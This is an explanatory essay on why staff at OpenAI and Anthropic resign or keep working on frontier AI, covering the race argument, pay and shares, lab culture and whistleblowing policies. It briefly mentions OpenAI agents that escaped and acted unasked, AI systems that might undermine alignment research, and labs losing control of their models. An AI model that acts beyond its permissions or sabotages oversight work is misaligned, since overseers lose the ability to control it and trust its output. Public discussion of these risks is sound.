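Some staff also spoke up that September because, they told CNN, they feared losing their leverage once AI could do their jobs. The researcher who had recently left a leading company said that recursive self-improvement might "substantially reduce staff's bargaining power", because models could replace many of them. On that reasoning, an employee who wants to influence a lab should do so early, whether by resigning or by speaking out. By contrast, Gladstone's interviewees said in 2024 that they stayed silent to keep their influence over later decisions.

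### How the companies replied

Neither company responded immediately to the Associated Press. Anthropic answered CNN by pointing to Hubinger's clarification about present models. That was an odd reply to Coxon, who had complained about the systems the company was trying to build next. Anthropic also told CBS that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". OpenAI declined to comment to three news outlets, according to paddo.

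Amodei told CNN on 13 September, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." They agreed that recursive self-improvement is dangerous. But Coxon had suggested a temporary ban on improving models, while Amodei had written in an essay on 12 September that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Amodei also did not accept that Anthropic should leave the race.

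OpenAI's executives were also calling for caution while the company developed more powerful models. On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI told reporters that it had started training a new model on 28 August. According to Nolan, the company said this model was significantly more powerful than Astra, its most capable released model. By then both companies had paused some tests and training while they investigated the summer's incidents.

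### Robinson and the earlier departures

David Robinson quit OpenAI after three and a half years, during which he led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for The Atlantic, he wrote that AI companies weren't being "nearly careful enough", and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. He wanted the labs to work with the rigour of a nuclear power plant.

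Robinson criticized what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. He called this trial and error. In a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he wrote that the approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the scale of these failures "is growing as systems get more capable". He gave the Hugging Face breach as an example.

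Trial and error works well when people can recover from each error and learn from it. If the failures keep growing, one could eventually be too large to recover from, so Robinson's argument matters for existential risk even though his main complaint was about carelessness. OpenAI replied that it continued to strengthen its safety and security practices.

Robinson was closer to the safety evidence than Coxon, because he had to write up OpenAI's test results before each release. He told NPR's Scott Simon that the "culture is broken" at OpenAI (*Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, Simon, 2026). But culture is hard to document, and a colleague on his team could have seen the same launches and thought the company was careful.

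The table lists Coxon and Robinson with seven other people who left OpenAI or Anthropic and publicly explained why. The last column is a judgment about whether the reason each person gave was existential risk.

| Person and role | Left | Reason given | Existential risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, governance researcher, OpenAI | April 2024 | Lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly around the arrival of artificial general intelligence | Yes |
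| Jan Leike, co-head of long-term alignment research, OpenAI | May 2024 | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | In part |
| Miles Brundage, senior adviser on readiness for advanced AI, OpenAI | October 2024 | Wanted independence and more freedom to publish | No |
| Steven Adler, safety researcher, OpenAI | November 2024 | Said two months later that the pace of AI terrified him | Unclear |
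| Mrinank Sharma, head of safeguards research, Anthropic | February 2026 | A world "in peril" from many connected crises, and a wish to live by his values | In part |
| Zoë Hitzig, researcher, OpenAI | February 2026 | Adverts in ChatGPT | No |
| Joe Benton, safety researcher, Anthropic | August 2026 | Humanity might not survive superintelligence, and the labs need outside checks | Yes |
| Jacob Coxon, pretraining researcher, Anthropic | September 2026 | Companies racing to superintelligence and "gambling with our lives" | Yes |
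| David Robinson, lead writer of launch safety reports, OpenAI | Autumn 2026 | A "broken" culture that isn't careful enough | Unclear |

Only three of the nine clearly left because of existential risk. Hitzig objected to a business decision that she thought would harm users, and her objection didn't depend on believing that AI threatens humanity's survival. Brundage warned that neither OpenAI nor any other lab was ready for artificial general intelligence, but he said he left mainly to do research and influence policy from outside.

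Sharma is the hardest to classify. Briefly's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* quotes him as writing that the danger came "not just from AI, or bioweapons", but from a series of crises. He also wrote that staff "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", but described no particular case. He planned to write and study poetry.

Later accounts have oversimplified Sharma's reasons. *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher warning AI could kill us* links Sharma's warning to the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, but he left in February, two months before the company announced it.

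News stories about "safety resignations" often also include Ilya Sutskever. Lichtenberg notes that Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 amid disputes over how much priority to give safety. But Sutskever didn't publicly give safety as his reason, and he wrote in his farewell message that he was confident the company would build artificial general intelligence that was "both safe and beneficial". He may have written this to be polite, or because OpenAI's rules on criticism by former staff constrained him.

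Not every departure is a protest. OpenAI reportedly dismissed three safety researchers in autumn 2026 over the alleged mishandling of sensitive information. Bot Mutiny notes that TechCrunch, which covered Robinson's resignation, reported no connection between it and the dismissals.

### What a resignation can show

A resignation is good evidence that someone is sincere, at least when they give something up by leaving. Coxon left two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested. He told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", which is a reasonable answer to critics who see talk of extinction as advertising.

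This is only a partial answer, because Coxon still owned shares in OpenAI, and a cynic could say that frightening stories about AI raise their value too. But he also accused OpenAI of acting irresponsibly and suggested a ban on improving models, which would be unlikely to raise its share price.

Resignations are poor evidence of how many staff agree with those who quit. About 16,000 people listed OpenAI or Anthropic as their employer on LinkedIn in July 2026, and the table has nine people, about one for every 1,800. If a tenth of the 16,000 were as worried as Hubinger, fewer than 1% of the worried would have quit publicly. If half were, about 0.1% would have. Both rates are plausible, so we can't infer from the number of resignations whether a tenth or half of staff are that worried.

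The nine people who left did not all decide independently. Coxon and Benton had been on Britain's maths olympiad team together, and Kokotajlo encouraged Coxon to leave. These ties don't make their reasons worse, but friends who have discussed a question provide less evidence than the same number of strangers who reached the same answer separately.

Some people who worry about extinction leave without announcing it, and nobody counts them. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements gave departing staff a strong financial reason to keep quiet. Others move between labs, as Leike did when he joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI. Coxon made the same move two years later, before he gave up on both companies. A list of public departures therefore misses some people who left over safety and includes others who were still willing to work on frontier AI.

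Robinson could describe himself as "among the longest-tenured employees" at OpenAI in large part because the company had grown, not necessarily because most of the earlier staff had left. OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023 and more than 10,000 on LinkedIn in July 2026. Even if nobody had left in between, fewer than 8% of the staff could have been there as long as he had.

The larger problem is that staff who stay may see the danger the same way as those who leave. Hubinger and Coxon had similar views of the danger, but they disagreed about whether someone so worried should work at Anthropic.

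### Are senior staff more worried?

Marks's claim about seniority could matter a lot, because senior staff see more of the unreleased models and know more about their company's plans. If they are frightened because of what they know, outsiders have a reason to be frightened too.

Some evidence fits his claim. Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders signed the July statement, and a lab researcher told Field and colleagues that leaders brought up their worries unprompted. Several of OpenAI's most senior researchers also expressed concern that September. In the AI Impacts survey, people who had thought a lot about the effects of advanced AI gave a higher median probability of disaster, and senior lab staff have presumably thought about those effects more than most.

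But journalists report what senior people say and mostly ignore junior ones, so we would hear about more worried executives even if senior staff were no more likely to worry. Mowshowitz also thinks that the organisers of the July statement concentrated on senior people, which would put more of them on the list. Coxon was fairly junior, and Gold and colleagues attribute much of the attention he got to Hubinger's reply.

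The claim also fits some companies better than others. Mark Zuckerberg criticised other labs for their gloom on the day that 62 Meta employees signed the statement. Marks works at Anthropic and may have been generalising from the company he knows best.

Anthropic's hiring history could make senior staff more worried than junior staff even if neither promotion nor secret knowledge affected anyone's views. Its founders left OpenAI because they were worried about safety, and they probably recruited people who felt the same. The company later hired thousands more, including salespeople and engineers who came for the pay or the interesting work. Suppose 60% of the first 200 employees feared extinction, but only 20% of the next 5,000 did. If the early employees now hold most of the senior jobs, senior staff will be much more likely to fear extinction than junior staff.

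A researcher could separate the two explanations by comparing people who joined the same lab in the same year and then rose to different levels. If the more senior people were more worried, and had become so since joining, something they learned on the job would be a likely cause. No lab has published such a comparison, and the July list gives too few job titles to substitute for one.

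## The reasons staff give for continuing the work

Staff who share Coxon's fears but stay usually argue that the world is better off with their company in the AI race, and that they do more good inside it than they could elsewhere. These claims need separate arguments, because a person might do good inside a company that the world would be better off without.

### The race argument

The race argument has three premises. Somebody will build superintelligence whether or not this company does. Things will probably go better if this company builds it first, or stays close enough to the front to influence whoever does. And the company's participation doesn't add enough danger to the race to cancel out that benefit. If all three are true, the company should continue its work.

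Samuel Marks of Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors, according to Nolan. Only the fear of competitors is a justification, since commercial pressure explains why a company continues but not why it should. The same week, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent applied the argument about competitors to countries, saying that America can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

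Joe Carlsmith relies on the race argument more heavily than most. He wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that the medical and economic benefits of advanced AI don't currently justify the existential risk of building superintelligence, and that the only viable justification is that someone else might build it anyway. He added that people can use this argument as a bad excuse, for example when they mainly want to be part of the action.

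An example with invented numbers shows what the argument depends on. Suppose a careful lab competes with several careless ones. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if the careful lab builds superintelligence first and 30% if a rival does. The careful lab has a 50% chance of being first if it stays in the race.

| What the careful lab does (invented numbers) | Risk if it is first | Risk if a rival is first | Overall risk |
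|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves | – | 30% | 30% |
| Stays, without affecting the speed of the race | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Stays, and the faster race adds 15 points to everyone's risk | 25% | 45% | 35% |

If the careful lab has no effect on the speed of the race, staying cuts the risk from 30% to 20%. But staying also adds a strong competitor, which may make every lab hurry and spend less time on safety. If that adds 15 percentage points to everyone's risk, staying raises the overall risk from 30% to 35%, and the lab should leave.

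The break-even point is the lab's chance of being first multiplied by its safety advantage over its rivals. Here that is half of 20 points, or 10 points. If the lab had only a one-in-five chance of being first, staying would do more harm than good if it added more than 4 points.

The break-even point also depends on what the lab's staff think of their rivals. If they believed a rival's superintelligence would carry a 50% risk instead of 30%, they could excuse 20 percentage points of added danger. Staff who want to continue the work therefore have an incentive to think poorly of their rivals.

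Shaya Zarkesh, who joined Anthropic in October 2024 and later led a research infrastructure team there, thinks this has happened at the company. Zarkesh left about three months before writing *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), partly because Zarkesh doubted that Anthropic's existence had made the world better off. Zarkesh believes the founders were sincere. But a company that justifies its speed by distrusting its competitors has an incentive to keep distrusting them. The more charitably its staff see OpenAI, the harder it is for them to defend their own acceleration on safety grounds.

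According to Zarkesh, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all. It then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. It also dropped a commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions. Zarkesh thinks the company sped up the race by advancing the frontier, putting pressure on OpenAI and Google, and helping Chinese developers, who could train their own models on Claude's answers.

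Nobody can check this by rerunning the last five years without Anthropic. Carlsmith tried the same thought experiment before he joined and felt worse about the world without the company, though he was less sure than he wanted to be that it did more good than harm. He noted that a fair comparison must include what Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing, which makes the exercise even harder.

Zarkesh also gives evidence that Anthropic is sometimes willing to fall behind for the sake of safety. The company had recently delayed its next big pretraining run, moved a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety work and let outside evaluators work inside the company.

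### Whether everyone has to race

The first premise, that somebody will build superintelligence regardless, is partly a prediction about what rivals would do if one side held back. Carlsmith argues in his essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (19 March 2026) that people often get the incentives wrong.

Staff tend to think of the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. Carlsmith offers a simple model with two countries. The chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first and 60% if the rival does, but the eventual chance is only 10% if neither rushes.

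If the rival is certain to rush, rushing looks sensible too, because it lowers the risk by ten points and you would rather win than lose. If the rival holds back, rushing raises your own risk from 10% to 50%, which you would accept only if you wanted very badly to win. So each side prefers to go slowly if the other goes slowly and to rush if the other rushes. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone.

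Rushing might be a mistake even when a rival is rushing. Carlsmith points out that two projects may fail for different reasons, in which case the second adds to the danger. If the failures in his model were completely independent, the chance of extinction would be 80% with both countries building and 60% with only the rival building.

In a stag hunt, a country that expects its rival to defect has a reason to defect, and then the rival does too. Zarkesh similarly complains that Anthropic's hawkish views of China and of its competitors have got in the way of cooperation. Katja Grace thinks people in AI safety gave up on slowing down AI too early. In AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*, she wrote that the first guess about whether to try should be "a strong 'probably'", whereas the customary answer was "of course not".

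Carlsmith acknowledges an important limit to his model. A government or company that doesn't believe in the danger won't see the 10% outcome as better, and may rush no matter what others do. This is also why he rejects the idea that Anthropic should leave the race simply because it would want everyone to leave. Some competitors have indicated that they would push ahead regardless.

Even willing governments would find a halt difficult to enforce. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power could catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. He thinks a large coalition of countries could probably enforce a pause for at least a few years, and that those years would be the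 most valuable for safety research, but he doubts it could last for decades.

A long pause might also do harm if a body strong enough to stop AI projects everywhere abused that power, or if democracies lost their lead to dictatorships. Carlsmith takes both dangers seriously. But he writes that if some futures require a slowdown for humanity to survive and we refuse to consider one, "then our plan is to die", so he still wants governments to build the means to slow down.

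Carlsmith knows that this position fits awkwardly with working at a frontier lab. He thinks Anthropic has a serious chance of causing or playing an important role in human extinction or disempowerment, and that everyone who works there should face this. He says the company might at some point have to drop out of the race alone, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

Holden Karnofsky, another Anthropic employee, has described when he would stop. In an interview quoted in the comments under *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he said he would want no part in a project whose AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, his decision would depend on whether a pause would bring regulation and make other companies stop, or those companies would dismiss it and continue. He stressed that he was speaking only for himself.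 His answer shows that much of the race argument is a political forecast, which a lab's researchers have no special skill in making.

### Influence from inside

An employee can also defend the job without defending the company. They can argue that the lab will carry on with or without them, that some useful work is easier to do there than anywhere else, and that they would do it better than whoever replaced them.

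Carlsmith thinks a lab is well placed to study frightening behaviour in the strongest models, set good standards for the industry, argue for regulation and share credible evidence of danger. He is wary of plans that rely on Anthropic doing these things when the commercial cost would be crippling. But he doesn't think his decision depends on whether Anthropic is good for the world. He knows people doing good safety work at organisations he considers much more likely to be harmful.

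He accepts that there is a presumption against this reasoning, because most employees strengthen whatever their employer is already doing. Someone at a harmful company should therefore expect to do harm unless their own work clearly counteracts the company's.

Carlsmith took a job working on Claude's constitution partly because he wanted to see how AI labs really work. He did so even though he has some sympathy with the objection that the worst danger comes from AI systems that disobey their instructions. On this view, writing "do not take over the world" is much easier than building a system that reliably obeys.

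He also worried that Anthropic was hiring too many of the people who care about AI safety. That could make them think alike and leave fewer people free to criticise the company. He admitted he was adding to this problem.

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team for METR. He describes former colleagues who feel trapped because they think less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, but that they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. He thinks political will is missing, and he doesn't expect it to appear while only the companies can see what their best models do. A lab could lose control of its systems and the public might never know. He also points out that companies would currently risk breaking antitrust law if they agreed to slow down together.

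Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, made the strongest public appeal for others to leave. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), published on 8 October, he addressed "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work". He granted that insiders have real reasons to stay, above all their access to information and resources. But he thought safety teams weren't slowing the race enough, partly because their work sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of shipping the next model.

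Bengio rejected the arguments that America must win the race against China and that each American company must beat the others, on the grounds that no country or company is ready to build such systems safely. He also quoted Coxon as saying that people inside the labs accept that the race is happening and decide to "put their head down" and make their own work as safe as possible.

This doesn't fully answer the race argument, because its defenders can agree that nobody is ready and still believe that their own lab is closer to ready than the others. Bengio's case for safety staff leaving also depends on their doing more good outside the companies, or on their departure slowing the companies down. He offers some support for the idea that they could do more good outside. LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build AI that is safe by design, had just received commitments of more than $200 million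 from Canada and Germany and was short of people. He therefore has an interest in recruiting the staff he is urging to leave, although he is also telling them where they could go.

Carlsmith had already replied to much of this. He agrees that restraint is extremely important but doesn't think people outside the labs are always better placed to achieve it, since labs can gather evidence of danger and support regulation. Also, if only the employees who agree with Bengio resigned, colleagues who worry less would make the next decision about whether to release a dangerous model. Bengio could answer that worried staff have been present for every such decision so far, and the race has sped up anyway.

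### Stronger models as a means to safety

Some staff believe that safety research requires powerful AI. Anthropic's founders argued that researchers can't study the worst problems without models advanced enough to have them. Pachocki went further in his September 2026 post "An Alien Mind", arguing that people will need more powerful AI to make the AI that follows it safer.

The argument for using AI to do alignment research is that human researchers are too few and too slow, that AI systems could soon do much of their work, and that people could trust those systems enough to use the results. Someone who accepts this argument and fears later models has a reason to build the next one, because it could help make the later ones safe.

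Pachocki didn't use the argument to defend going as fast as possible. Axios quotes him saying that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who has absorbed the stakes, and that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, lists among his main points that OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own when necessary, but can't solve the problem alone. Another is that companies can choose which abilities to develop, and have so far mostly steered towards recursive self-improvement, along with automated alignment researchers.

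Carlsmith supports automated alignment research, but he describes serious problems with trusting AI systems to do it. In his account, developers will either get lucky or have to ask AI systems to solve the alignment problem for them. Those systems will have faults, some might be trying to undermine the work, and people will find it increasingly hard to check the systems' output. The work would also have to be done quickly, under commercial pressure, in a field where researchers can't learn from the most serious failures by trial and error.

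The best reply is that there may be a range in which models are strong enough to help with the research but too weak to take over. Nobody knows how wide that range is. If it exists, a company should try to reach it and stay there for as long as possible. Carlsmith accordingly sees this research as the main use for the time gained by a slowdown. The argument therefore gives staff a reason to build models up to that range and then slow down.

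### The expected benefits

AI might also cure diseases, in which case every year of delay would mean more deaths. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei predicted that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five or ten.

About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the world's population. If safe superintelligence would prevent all those deaths, which is a generous assumption, then delaying it by a year gives each living person a 0.75% chance of dying before it arrives. The delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the chance of an AI catastrophe by more than 0.75 percentage points. Nick Bostrom used a model of this kind in 2026. Carlsmith reports Bostrom's conclusion that, for people alive today, a delay of a few years at most would usually be worthwhile, even if the initial risk from superintelligence were as high as 99%. Whether a longer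 delay is worthwhile depends on how fast the risk falls in the meantime.

Carlsmith accepts the method but draws a more cautious conclusion from it. He also considers civilisation as a whole, and assumes a 0.1% yearly risk of some other existential catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic. A year of delay is then justified if it cuts the risk from AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on whose interests count. He thinks delay would easily achieve this for at least a few years, since researchers would make the easiest improvements first. He calls it "a morally glaring omission" to ignore future generations, for whom a few years' wait is trivial compared with extinction.

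The same arithmetic weakens some people's case for a pause. If the total risk were only 1%, a delay could remove at most one percentage point, and about 1% of people die of ordinary causes every 16 months. A long pause would then do people alive now more harm than good. The benefits are therefore a good reason to keep working for someone who thinks the danger is small or that waiting won't reduce it, but a poor one for someone like Carlsmith, who puts the danger at 10% or more and thinks time would help.

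### The belief that the danger is remote

Some people in the field don't need any of these justifications, because they don't think they are doing anything very dangerous. When others called for a pause, Yann LeCun said the field would have to get through "Dog-like AI" before reaching "God-like AI", according to American Affairs. On this view, if existing systems lack abilities that a dangerous one would need, there will be time to make them safe later, and stopping now would sacrifice useful technology for nothing.

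The claim about missing abilities has become harder to defend. Axios reported that by September 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which are among the hardest in mathematics. But the sceptics in Field's survey saw AI as a tool without goals of its own, and the proof doesn't refute that, because a model can be brilliant at mathematics without any wish to harm people. OpenAI's escaped agents are more relevant evidence, because they did something nobody had asked them to do.

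Sceptics can also point out that most models behave well, and Hubinger agrees. Writing as evhub (2025) in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he called most current models "pretty well aligned" and said he might trust the ideals of one of them, Claude 3 Opus, over those of a typical person. But he remained very worried about future systems, so two colleagues could agree about every model they had tested and still disagree about whether to continue.

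Bengio used to hold a version of this belief, telling himself that any catastrophic risks were remote and that others would find solutions in time. He now calls this motivated reasoning, "believing what I needed to believe" to keep doing work he loved. He changed his mind after the release of ChatGPT, which was more capable than he had expected.

His confession doesn't show that other sceptics are deceiving themselves, since a person can reach a convenient conclusion for good reasons. Carlsmith suggests a fairer test, which is to ask sceptics what they would think about slowing AI down if they came to believe in the danger, and what it would take to convince them. If an employee can say in advance what evidence would convince them, their view is at least open to change.

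### Pay and shares

Lab employees have a lot of money at stake. Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in June 2026, and Nolan reported in September that its valuation could approach $2 trillion. At $2 trillion, a 0.001% stake would be worth $20 million. OpenAI was reportedly aiming for a valuation of more than $1 trillion. Neither company has published what its typical employee owns, but a commenter on Carlsmith's post in late 2025 put Anthropic's offers to mid-level engineers and researchers at about $550,000.

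Critics suspect that such sums affect people's judgment. When one of them asked Carlsmith why he would accept shares while helping to decide how Claude should behave, he agreed that the conflict of interest was real. If a lab dropped out of the race, its employees could lose a lot of money, and its leaders would lose the most. He decided to take the shares anyway, at least for now. He wanted to give some of the money away, but he also mentioned his family and the freedom to choose later work. Shares make up a large part of the pay at these companies, so refusing them would have meant giving up much of his income. He also noted that if only safety staff had to refuse shares, talented researchers would have another reason to choose capabilities work.

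An Anthropic employee replied in the same discussion that the value of their shares hardly affected their decisions. They said they couldn't recall thinking about it when they argued internally for things that would cost the company money. Another commenter answered that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. The employee agreed and listed biases they considered much stronger: their friends, a secure and prestigious job, a dislike of hurting people's feelings, and the pleasure of having inside knowledge.

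Some staff have promised shares to charity. One commenter had made a legally binding pledge to give away half, and expected to donate most of the rest. Anthropic encouraged this by matching donations. Relatively early employees could give up to 50% of their shares with a 3-to-1 match, and later employees up to 25% with a 1-to-1 match.

These pledges are good evidence that the people who make them aren't mainly trying to get rich, but they don't remove the incentive to keep the share price high. If an early employee with $10 million in shares pledged half, charities would receive $20 million with the match. If the price fell by half before the donation, and the match fell with it, the charities would lose $10 million and the employee $2.5 million. Someone who cares deeply about those charities might worry about the company's success even more than a selfish colleague would.

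People who leave before their shares vest no longer have the incentive, at least for that company. Coxon left Anthropic before his shares vested, and *Good people refuse to do bad things* (Antonin, 2026) points out that he still described the company's safety work as sincere.

Many staff say that AI might kill everyone, which Zarkesh's account explains more easily than money does. On this account, people who think of themselves as altruists find it very painful to consider that their work may be harmful, and believing that their rivals are worse lets them admit the danger and carry on. Zarkesh noticed the full extent of this only after leaving the company and having hundreds of conversations with people outside it. Those who leave are under a similar pressure, because they have given up a career and want to believe they were right to.

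## Accounts of working life inside the companies

Reporters and former employees have described daily life at Anthropic and OpenAI in some detail. They say people at both companies work hard, guard secrets closely and mostly believe in what they are doing, but that Anthropic staff talk more about extinction. Much of the evidence about other labs comes from lawsuits, leaks and an outside scorecard.

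### Anthropic

Kevin Roose, a technology columnist for The New York Times, spent several weeks at Anthropic in 2023, at the company's invitation, as it prepared to release Claude 2. In *Anthropic's Claude Is Competing With ChatGPT. Even Its Builders Fear AI* (2023), he writes that he thought he might hear an optimistic account of AI's potential, but staff "were more interested in scaring me".

Dread was "a dominant theme" of the conversations, though not all of them were about existential risk. One worker said he often had trouble falling asleep because he was so worried about AI. Another told Roose there was a 20% chance that a rogue AI would destroy humanity within a decade. Some compared themselves to Robert Oppenheimer, and a history of the Manhattan Project was popular among the staff.

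Roose's impression became less dark as he stayed longer. Ben Mann, a co-founder, told him he was "not too concerned". Roose at first saw Mann as an exception, but he came to think that many of Mann's colleagues felt much the same. They worried obsessively about what would happen if nobody solved alignment in time, but they also believed that people could solve it.

Jared Kaplan, then Anthropic's chief scientist, said nobody had set out to create a gloomy mood. He said many people arrived sceptical of long-term dangers and became concerned when they saw how quickly the models were improving. But Roose reports that many early employees were effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and took up AI risk early. They had probably been worried before they applied. Both explanations may be right, and a visitor who meets people once can't tell how much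 each contributed.

Roose was Anthropic's guest, and he noted that its reputation for caution had helped its image and given its executives more influence with lawmakers. Employees who sounded frightened in front of him were therefore not hurting the company. However, when Joe Benton and Jacob Coxon left three years later, they also described its staff as taking the danger seriously, and neither had much reason to flatter the company.

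Anthropic had 160 employees when Roose visited. Even if all of them had stayed, they would have made up about 3% of its staff in September 2026. His article is good evidence about the people who built the company, but weak evidence about the thousands who joined later.

Gideon Lewis-Kraus of The New Yorker first visited Anthropic in May 2025 and found it much more guarded. He writes in *What Is Claude?* that the headquarters had no sign outside and that outsiders could enter only two of the company's ten floors. Guards stopped him whenever he strayed, and someone escorted him to the bathroom. Anthropic banned almost all branded clothing and gifts, and a notice at the exit reminded staff to hide their badges. Lewis-Kraus thought the precautions were probably justified, since people sometimes lurked outside with telephoto lenses.

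His opening scenes are playful. Employees gossiped about Claude the way staff at other technology companies gossip about their bosses. They had put the model in charge of a small lunchroom shop to see whether it could run a business, and they amused themselves by asking it for medieval weapons and inventing discount codes. After one engineer ordered a tungsten cube, nearly everyone wanted one, and an accidental sale of the cubes cut the shop's net worth by 17% in a day.

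These scenes don't show that staff had stopped worrying. Roose had written about the company's fears, while Lewis-Kraus was writing about its attempts to understand what Claude is. The shop was also a serious test of how well a model could manage a long task with little help.

### OpenAI

The best-known insider's description of OpenAI, Calvin French-Owen's *Reflections on OpenAI*, is friendly. French-Owen, who had founded a software company before he joined, published it three weeks after leaving. He worked at OpenAI as an engineer from May 2024 to June 2025, according to Shibu's *Here's What It's Like to Work at OpenAI* (2025). He left on good terms, called the job one of the best moves he had made and said he might return. He is therefore probably inclined to be kind to OpenAI, so the points where he supports its critics deserve more weight.

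He wrote that safety was "more of a thing than you might guess" from reading those critics. Many people worked on it, but he saw more attention to practical risks than to theoretical ones (an intelligence explosion and AI systems that seek power). Some people worked on the theoretical risks, but "it's not the focus". The practical risks included hate speech, self-harm, biological weapons and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to a model in text it reads. He also thought OpenAI should publish much more of its safety work.

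Coxon, who worked at OpenAI during the same period, made a similar observation much less kindly, saying that many people there hadn't taken in what was at stake for civilisation. The two men did different jobs and had opposite opinions of the company, so their agreement makes it likely that many OpenAI staff thought less about losing control of AI than their counterparts at Anthropic did. They may still have thought a lot about other catastrophes, such as a biological weapon killing millions.

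French-Owen's description of the pace of work also fits a critic's. His team of about 17 people built Codex, an AI agent that writes software, in seven weeks. He came back early from paternity leave to help. Most nights he worked until 11 or midnight and was back in the office at seven the next morning, and he worked most weekends. The night before the launch, five people stayed up until four in the morning to get the system running.

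French-Owen and David Robinson both describe a company that moves very fast. French-Owen remembered this as one of the highlights of his career, but Robinson thought the pace left too little room for care.

OpenAI was also "a very secretive place". French-Owen couldn't tell anyone in detail what he was working on, and the company divided its internal chat into separate workspaces with different permissions. But he regularly read news about OpenAI in the press before anyone had announced it internally, so some of his colleagues were evidently talking to reporters.

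He warned against treating the company as a single culture. It had grown from a little over 1,000 people to more than 3,000 in his one year there, which put him among the longest-serving 30%. He compared the early OpenAI to Los Alamos, with scientists exploring the edge of their field, and said that people who had been there longest were more likely to still see it as a research lab or a nonprofit working for the public good. This supports the suggestion that a lab's early employees have different beliefs from the people it hires once it has a successful product. He also attributed about 70% of leaders' departures to how quickly their jobs had changed, so an executive's exit may have nothing to do with safety.

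The journalist Karen Hao has studied OpenAI for longer and is much more critical. She told PBS that she was the first journalist to profile OpenAI and spent three days there in August 2019, soon after it created a for-profit arm. Executives and employees insisted to her that the company's mission hadn't changed.

Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025) draws on interviews with more than 260 people who worked for OpenAI or were close to it, according to Big Think. Hao argues that the company has come to resemble a colonial empire, taking resources and exploiting labour while claiming to raise humanity to a higher state. Big Think's interviewer described the culture in the book as "kind of cultish".

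Hao has far more sources than French-Owen and no stake in the company's success. But people with a grievance may be more willing to talk to a critical reporter, and a writer arguing a strong thesis has to select her material. French-Owen describes what it is like to work at OpenAI, whereas Hao also covers what the company does to people elsewhere. Scientific American's *OpenAI's Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI* notes that she interviewed low-paid workers around the world. French-Owen believed that everyone he met at OpenAI was "actually trying to do the right thing", which could be true even if Hao is right about the harm.

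### What staff may say outside

Most technology companies forbid staff to reveal trade secrets. Someone who signs a non-disparagement agreement also promises not to criticise the company, even if the criticism is true and reveals no secrets.

Under the exit terms that OpenAI dropped in 2024, an employee who had already earned $2 million in shares and wouldn't promise to stay silent risked losing all of it.

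French-Owen left the following year, so his praise is more credible than it would have been under the old rules, when outsiders could not know whether a former employee was free to criticize the company.

Anthropic publicly gave up non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements in July 2024, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Meta has continued to enforce one. An emergency arbitration ruling forbids Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook, from promoting her memoir, *Careless People*, or disparaging the company. Each breach could cost her $50,000. The case isn't about Meta's AI research, but it shows researchers there the kind of financial penalty they might face for speaking out.

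What staff say in public depends on what their company informally tolerates as well as on their contracts. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks backed Coxon in public while they worked at Anthropic. Staff are more likely to do this at a company whose chief executive also talks about the dangers of AI, and they may be less free to criticise the company's product launches or deals.

A whistleblowing policy sets out how employees can report wrongdoing and how the company will protect them. In mid-2025, OpenAI was the only company in the Future of Life Institute's index that had published its full policy, and it did so only after journalists exposed its non-disparagement terms, according to the *FLI AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025*. Anthropic had also published its full policy by mid-2026. Google DeepMind and Meta had only shared some details with the institute or published related material, such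 as a policy on harassment.

In November 2025 the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* gave similar average scores to the policies of Google (4.9 out of 10), OpenAI (4.8) and Anthropic (4.7), although only OpenAI's was easy for staff and others to find.

By July 2026 the four leading American companies all scored full marks for protecting people who report breaches of the company's own safety commitments. But OpenAI and Meta scored zero for protecting people who raise concerns about AI risk with outside safety bodies or regulators, while Anthropic and Google scored ten. All four did badly on the later stages of the process, such as the standards for investigating a report, so an employee could raise a concern safely but have no assurance that it would be investigated properly.

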